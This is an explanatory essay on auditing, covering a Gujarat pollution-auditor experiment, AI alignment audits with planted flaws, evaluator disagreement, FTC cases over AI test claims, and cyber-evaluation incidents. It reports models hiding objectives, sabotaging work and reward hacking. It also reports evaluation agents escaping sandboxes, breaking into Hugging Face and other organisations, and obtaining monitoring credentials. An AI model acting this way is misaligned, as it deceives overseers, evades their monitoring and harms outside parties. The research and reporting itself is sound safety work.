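Debates about who should pay auditors depend on how far money distorts their findings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that measured this distortion, run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat on 473 industrial plants.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

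The plants had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution, and each normally chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480, which for most plants was less than the work cost to do. Some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken.

Duflo and colleagues chose about half the plants at random, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the auditors whose readings differed most from the colleges' to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

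Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had therefore reported at most about one in eight violations. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

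Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it honestly. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes hardest, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

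The experiment can't show what paying auditors from a central fund would achieve alone, because Duflo and colleagues introduced it together with random assignment and re-measurement. They think the parts depend on one another. For example, if nobody checks the readings, a plant can still bribe an auditor who receives a fixed fee. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that these payments had a separate effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised when they began.

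Gujarat's old audit system had several protections that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. False reporting was common anyway, so accreditation and rotation may achieve little for AI unless somebody also checks the auditors' findings.

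Other parts of the experiment are harder to transfer to AI. A college could re-measure a chimney's smoke with the same instruments the auditor had used, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring a model's hidden tendencies. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Its regulator had the power to punish polluters, and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had good reason to clean up once the reports became accurate.

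### Flaws planted on purpose

An honest auditor may still miss a flaw in an AI model. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant one and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this objective secret. Three of four teams discovered the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The successful teams could study the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

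One team's failure could be due to skill or luck. But when Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, tools for searching the training data and reading the model's internals mattered most, according to its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Auditors with only black-box access have also failed to identify models that deliberately hide what they can do.

Outsiders seldom get the access that helped those three teams. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders had rarely, if ever, received training data as of January 2026. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that white-box access had proved useful on open models, but no outside evaluator had yet piloted it on a closed one.

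Later experiments planted a wider range of flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose their flaws. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses at the flaw. It succeeded if any guess was right.

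Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. With such users, the models did this about 70% of the time.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. They mixed these with two benign versions and gave a researcher two hours to tell them apart using the results of an automated audit.

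| Planted flaw | Auditor | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| The secret objective from 2025 (Anthropic) | One AI agent | 13% |
| | Many agents with pooled findings | 42% |
| 14 kinds of flaw (Sheshadri and colleagues) | AI agent that could only chat | 35.5% |
| | The same agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| Loyalty to a politician (Lamerton and Roger) | Fixed black-box tests | 0% |
| | The same tests, by auditors who knew the politician | 0% to 17%, depending on test and model |
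| Sabotage (Treutlein and colleagues) | AI agent alone | 1 of 3 |
| | AI agent and a person | 3 of 3 |

Detection rates vary too much for an auditor to quote a single figure. In AuditBench, they depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since an auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model would raise many false alarms.

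AuditBench also complicates the case for white-box access, because tools that read the model's internals did worse overall than the best black-box tool. That tool has a second model write many openings, which the target continues as plain text outside the usual chat format. Ordinary chatbots don't allow this, so an outside auditor would still need the developer's cooperation.

Lamerton and Roger's fixed tests failed to detect the loyalty even when the auditors knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. Screening the training data worked better. An AI monitor that rated samples picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were common. An auditor with access to the data could have caught a flaw that black-box tests missed.

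The sabotage experiment shows that an auditor can collect the right evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but left it out of its overall report for two of the three saboteurs. Their average scores also looked normal because thousands of other conversations contained milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

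Auditors can also report flaws that don't exist. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on a model with no planted flaw. When the prompt forbade the model from denying that it had a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that there was nothing to find. Vague, harmless-sounding goals that could describe almost any model often misled it. An auditor so prone to reporting flaws would have a high detection rate in a game where every model has one, but its warnings would be of little use to a developer.

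### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them through brief extra training, which changes a small and recognisable part of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws arising in ordinary training may be more spread out. In most of these games, the auditors also know that the model has a flaw. Evaluators who have examined many harmless models may search the next one less carefully.

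Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones in some ways. Researchers often train a model to deny its planted flaw, and a model with a natural flaw may not deny it. Accidents in training would rarely produce a flaw as narrow as loyalty to one politician, triggered only by extremists. A model's other misbehavior can also make the planted flaw harder to pick out. All five models in the sabotage experiment misbehaved more than the Claude models that customers use. Treutlein and colleagues think their agent would have caught every saboteur unaided if it had compared them with an ordinary production model.

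Planted flaws can also differ in strength, and an auditor who misses one that barely shows hasn't necessarily done a bad job. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used seven of the smaller models released with AuditBench, selected by how clearly each showed its flaw compared with the original model. Weak flaws are probably less of a problem for the detection rates in the table, which come from larger models that all showed their flaws more often than the original model did.

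Kane and colleagues also studied natural flaws, which can be just as hard to find. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes outputs false claims that it has run code. Their test prompts did not reveal this, and other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger it.

Kane and colleagues' own method is to train a small fraction of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. If the model already has the tendency, it should pick up the behaviour faster. With only 5% of those parameters trained, Qwen reached 64% of the fabrication score it reached with all of them trained. For two behaviours that the search hadn't found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. An auditor has to guess the behaviour but not what triggers it. They haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

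### From a detection rate to a passed audit

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is an overt saboteur, and then an audit like Anthropic's, with a person and an agent, clears it. Anthropic's audit caught three saboteurs out of three. Taken at face value, that result means this kind of audit never misses a saboteur, so the risk is now zero.

Three successes can't support such a strong conclusion, because an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time. The 95% lower bound on the audit's detection power is therefore 37%. At that power, the chance that the model is a saboteur and passes is 0.10 × 0.63, or 0.063. If benign models always pass, the chance that it is benign and passes is 0.90. By Bayes' rule, the risk after a pass is 0.063 / 0.963, or about 6.5%. If one benign model in five failed the audit, the risk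 would be about 8%, because fewer of the models that pass would be benign.

If the auditors had caught 30 saboteurs out of 30, the lower bound on their detection rate would be about 90%, and a pass would reduce the risk to about 1%. But these figures apply only to saboteurs that don't hide. If half of real saboteurs would hide well enough to always escape, the risk after a pass would be nearly 6%, even if the auditors had caught all 30 in the test. Anthropic would therefore learn more from testing its auditors on a few well-hidden saboteurs than on many more obvious ones.

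### Who the model thinks is asking

A model may also treat a tester differently from a customer. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI research group Transluce and its collaborators gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers. The rest were invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already shows the model a logged-in user's email address, so the researchers mainly had to change that address and a short note about the person.

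Claude had to predict its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to borderline requests. It was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted when the user was a well-known person in AI than when the user was an ordinary person. Its estimated chance of solving problems was also 1.5 percentage points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It refused borderline requests about equally often with both groups. The shifts were smaller but in the same direction when the users were invented employees of the same organisations.

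Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its predicted behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to question the motive behind a borderline request. Zhong and colleagues think this is an accident of training and found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment.

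They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for Askell in 22 models, and the difference was statistically significant in 16 of those. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3% of cases, although their answers still shifted. Among recent models, Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. So for most new models, testers can't rely on the written reasoning to find out whether their identity has affected a result.

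Average shifts of one or two points would rarely change the outcome of an audit. The tasks were also short, and a pilot with a more objective task, spotting cheating in transcripts, found no effect. But an evaluator whose email address names a safety institute could easily repeat some tests under an ordinary identity. Tests that use only invented people, on the other hand, could miss a model that behaves differently towards someone powerful.

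### When testers disagree

Two competent teams can test the same model and get different results. Government institutes have run joint tests since November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean teams led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Joint tests can reveal differences in method, and experiments that change one choice at a time show how much those differences can affect the results.

One such choice is how to word a question. UK AISI tested whether models admit to being AI when a user asks. Among 17 text models, the share of the time they did so ranged from 8% to 92%. The phrasing of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in responses, compared with 10% to 18% for the choice of model. Two institutes that each wrote their own questions could therefore disagree about which model is more honest, even if neither made a mistake.

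The results of automated audits can depend on the material operators give the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to look for cheating on programming tasks. In Petri, one model (the auditor) invents scenarios to test another (the target), and a panel of models scores the results from 1 to 10. When the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average cheating score in one pairing of auditor and target rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the benchmark without the records had much the same effect. In another comparison, giving the auditor a real codebase to make its scenarios more realistic lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

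A team that wants to know whether a model can be led to cheat should trust the higher scores, because they show that it can. Neither the higher nor the lower scores measure how often the model cheats in ordinary use. Slater and colleagues found that the choice of material had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they tested, flattery and compliance with harmful instructions, so a team can't simply correct for it.

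The judges also differ. The three models on Slater and colleagues' panel scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so two teams using different judges could report different scores for the same transcripts.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and judges when they compare models, even if the prompts differ. Its guidance doesn't cover red teaming or tests of how a model tends to behave, and it leaves most questions about testing agents to other documents. Slater and colleagues found that scores in those areas depended heavily on the set-up. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

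## What happened after systems had been tested

When two teams disagree about a system, watching what it does afterwards can show who was right. Researchers have seldom done this for AI. One exception is OpenAI's comparison of predicted and actual misbehaviour in ChatGPT, which covered ordinary use rather than attacks. Most of the other evidence comes from regulators' cases against particular companies and from developers' accounts of their own accidents.

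### Advertising that went beyond the test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, took action against three companies in 2024 and 2025 over claims about AI products. Each product had been tested, and the FTC alleged that the results didn't support the advertising. All three companies settled.

| Company and product | Advertised claim | Test result | Outcome |
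|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapon scanners | Detects all weapons | Missed large knives 42% of the time | Court order, December 2024 |
| IntelliVision, face recognition | Among the most accurate on the market, with no racial or gender bias | Outside the top 100 on one measure of error; error rates varied by sex and region of birth | FTC order, January 2025 |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98.3% accurate | At best 74.5% accurate on non-academic text | FTC order, August 2025 |

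Evolv sells scanners that people walk through at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. In October 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested them at a stadium in Ohio. Its public report gave them 2.84 out of 3. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported in 2022 that a private version gave them only 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives. The scanners had missed the knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, presumably 10 times, so the true miss rate could have been anywhere from 22% to 63%, and even 22% would contradict a claim to detect all weapons.

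A product with full marks on nine equally weighted items and 1.3 on the tenth would still average 2.83, almost the score NCS4 published. IPVM, the security research firm that obtained the private report, says the scoring gave far more weight to features such as working lights than to finding weapons. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* also says that Evolv drafted the scoring criteria, paid for the test and went through at least 14 drafts of the report with NCS4. Two people familiar with the costs put the fee at about $20,000. The full report was 52 pages long and the public version was 25, according to NBC Chicago.

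NCS4 replied that Evolv had only given feedback and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. It added that its reports are not "a validation of capabilities", although Evolv had advertised this one as a validation. Evolv said that publishing the details would show people how to get weapons past its scanners. This is a good reason to withhold which knives the scanners miss, but customers could safely have learned that the scanners miss some knives. The evaluators had recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

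The FTC alleged that Evolv's description of the test was itself deceptive. Evolv had called NCS4 "fully independent", but according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the agency alleged that Evolv didn't disclose its part in designing the test and removing bad results from the report. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products or about "testing, or the results of any testing". It also let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and its interim chief executive said the inquiry concerned "past marketing language", according to BBC News' *US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story*.

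Evolv made a similar mistake in Britain, where it said an independent company had "tested and validated" its system. Silicon UK reports that that company, Metrix NDT, said it had run tests but that judging the results wasn't its job.

Events in schools matched the private report better than the public one. In October 2022, seven months after NCS4 published its score, someone got a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner at a school and stabbed a student. Staff then made the scanner more sensitive, and the FTC says the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. A test that reported both missed weapons and false alarms at each setting would have shown schools this trade-off.

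Real use can't replace such a test because nobody knows how many weapons the scanners missed. In a New York subway trial, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and staff recovered 12 knives, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. If the scanners found all 12, about one alarm in 11 was correct, but the detection rate is unknown. NCS4 could measure a detection rate, even with only 24 walkthroughs, because the testers knew who was carrying a knife.

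IntelliVision submitted its software to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST published the results on its website. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the software wasn't among the best 100 in December 2023 for false non-matches, which occur when software fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person. This undermines the company's claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but it doesn't mean that the software worked badly, since the differences between leading products may be small.

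IntelliVision claimed its software had "zero gender or racial bias," but NIST's results showed several differences between groups. The company also lacked adequate tests for its claim that no photo or video could fool the software. It made claims like these for years while its test results were public, so publishing results does little good unless somebody compares them with the advertising.

Workado's 98.3% accuracy figure came from a test on research abstracts. Students in Norway had trained the model to recognise abstracts written by ChatGPT, but Workado sold access to it mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results, which were much worse, according to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*.

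The FTC simplified the results too. It announced that "independent testing" had found 53% accuracy, no better than a coin toss. The testers were independent of Workado, but they had built the model. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model identified, while its best overall accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%. If both figures come from one test and half the texts in it were written by people, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. It would miss nearly half of AI-written essays but seldom flag an honest student's work.

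These cases don't show how often companies misuse test results, because the FTC acts against companies it already suspects. To estimate that, someone would have to compare a random sample of advertisements with the tests behind them.

### A test that broke into another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and turned off the filters used in customers' versions, as is normal in capability tests. It believed the test environment was highly isolated. The models got out through the one connection they had been given and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) says they were "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

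The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a test environment can endanger the monitoring meant to protect it.

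OpenAI had received warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A more sensitive monitor wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the existing one had raised the alarm. If a monitor flags 90% of escapes but staff stop the test after only a third of those alerts, they halt 30% of escapes. Anyone reviewing a company's safeguards therefore needs to know how staff responded to earlier alerts as well as how many attacks a monitor can detect.

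OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but by the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had already stopped it and begun its own investigation. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

Like other cheating in hacking tests, the theft would have inflated the benchmark score but was also a sign of dangerous skill. AISI had found in tests on simulated networks that models like GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long attacks. OpenAI links the incident to those tests and concludes that these abilities apply in the real world. A single case can support that conclusion, but it can't show how often such an attack would succeed.

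The investigation also found a possible cause in training. Some models had received rewards after working around a broken or missing tool in ways OpenAI hadn't intended. One had copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received credit for completing the task. A scoring program that doesn't detect cheating can inflate test results, and developers who use it in training may also teach the next model to cheat.

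Better isolation would help, but Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. Some developers may be less worried than he is. Chris Canal of EquiStamp said one developer had suggested letting its model look for new software flaws on the open internet, which would have saved the cost of buying information about them.

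### Incidents that went unnoticed for months

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs from its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The security firm Irregular had built the test environments. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access, and neither company had noticed.

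The search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while it was collecting records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic says this search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

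Finding all four incidents again is only modest evidence that the wider search worked, since a search that detects 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what these incidents looked like, so the search may have been better at finding them than at finding unfamiliar ones. A better check would be to plant a few varied, invented incidents among the transcripts, as researchers plant flaws in models.

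Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written in their reasoning that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had misread or ignored evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

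Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by rerunning the models from points in the middle of each incident. When it gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the incident because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that no real harm was taking place. Other safeguards, including the cyber filters Anthropic uses on released models, would have blocked the incident.

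The reruns also weakened one of July's more hopeful findings. The newest of the three models had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, and Anthropic had cited this as grounds for "cautious optimism". In most reruns, the same model kept attacking. A single incident can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Anthropic had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. It has now built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly badly about 30% of the time across this and related tests. But they did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was, so the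 result may be weak evidence of how they would treat real systems.

The failure rate depends on which runs are counted. The six runs that Anthropic reported in July were about one in 23,500 of the runs it had reviewed. With the January run included, the rate across all 481 million transcripts was about one in 69 million. In the test designed to imitate the incident, the rate was 80%. The rates differ so much because many of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, while the test put the model in the situation that had caused trouble. None of these rates measures the risk to an ordinary customer. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in normal use, where the safeguards are on and nobody has told Claude to attack anything.

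Using an outside tester didn't prevent these incidents, and it added another company whose assumptions could be wrong. Closing the accidental internet connection would have prevented all four incidents but not a fifth, which AISI reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside partners who test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also given METR access to staff and transcripts for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

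### Contest rates and real hijackings

Anthropic could count its incidents because it had records of the tests. No comparable public count seems to exist for prompt injection in ordinary use. Public reports usually describe one hijacking, or a weakness that a researcher demonstrated, and seldom include the number of failed attempts. They can show that prompt injection works outside contests, but they don't provide a success rate to compare with the 0.5% to 8.5% in Gray Swan's contest on hidden hijacking.

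Attacks could succeed less often per attempt outside the competition, because real attackers usually know less than the contestants did. Someone who sends a malicious email may not know what the recipient will ask the assistant to do, or even which model will read it. Filters and bans would also stop some attacks.

Other differences could make it higher. Criminals can rehearse in private, and they may concentrate on badly protected assistants that have access to money or valuable files. Unlike contestants, who earn prizes for making an agent do something pointless, thieves have no reason to bother with such attacks. They will probably deceive the user directly if that is easier than hijacking the assistant.

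Many attacks on systems in use would never become public. In a contest, a judge checks every submission, but a company may not know it has been attacked. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that its models had broken into, neither of the two it could reach had detected anything. A hijacked assistant that hides its actions could be even harder to notice, because it uses access the customer gave it. Companies that do notice an attack may keep quiet to protect their reputation.

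A model's popularity can also reverse a ranking based on reported incidents. Suppose attackers send a million malicious emails to assistants built on model A and succeed 0.5% of the time, and send 20,000 to assistants built on model B and succeed 8.5% of the time. They hijack A's assistants 5,000 times and B's 1,700 times. If one in a thousand hijackings becomes public, there will be about five reports about A and two about B, although B is 17 times as easy to hijack.

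No published study appears to have tested whether contest rankings predict real incidents. Gray Swan replayed attacks on other models, but this tested only whether the attacks transfer within the same simulated scenarios. To test the rankings against real incidents, researchers would need to know how many attacks each system received and how many succeeded, and to look equally hard for successes on each. Most of this information is available only to the companies that run the systems, and they would have to look for hijackings that no customer had reported.

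A company like Larkspur could run a more limited test itself. With customers' consent, it could plant harmless hidden instructions in emails that its assistant reads, such as a request to include a certain word in the summary, and count how often the assistant obeys. Unlike incident reports, this test would show how many attempts were made, although the planted instructions might be easier or harder to resist than a criminal's. If Larkspur tested several models, about 120 planted emails per model would usually be enough to distinguish an attack success rate of 0.5% from one of 8.5%. It would need about 20,000 per model to distinguish 1.0% from 1.3%, the rates for two neighbouring Claude models in the contest.
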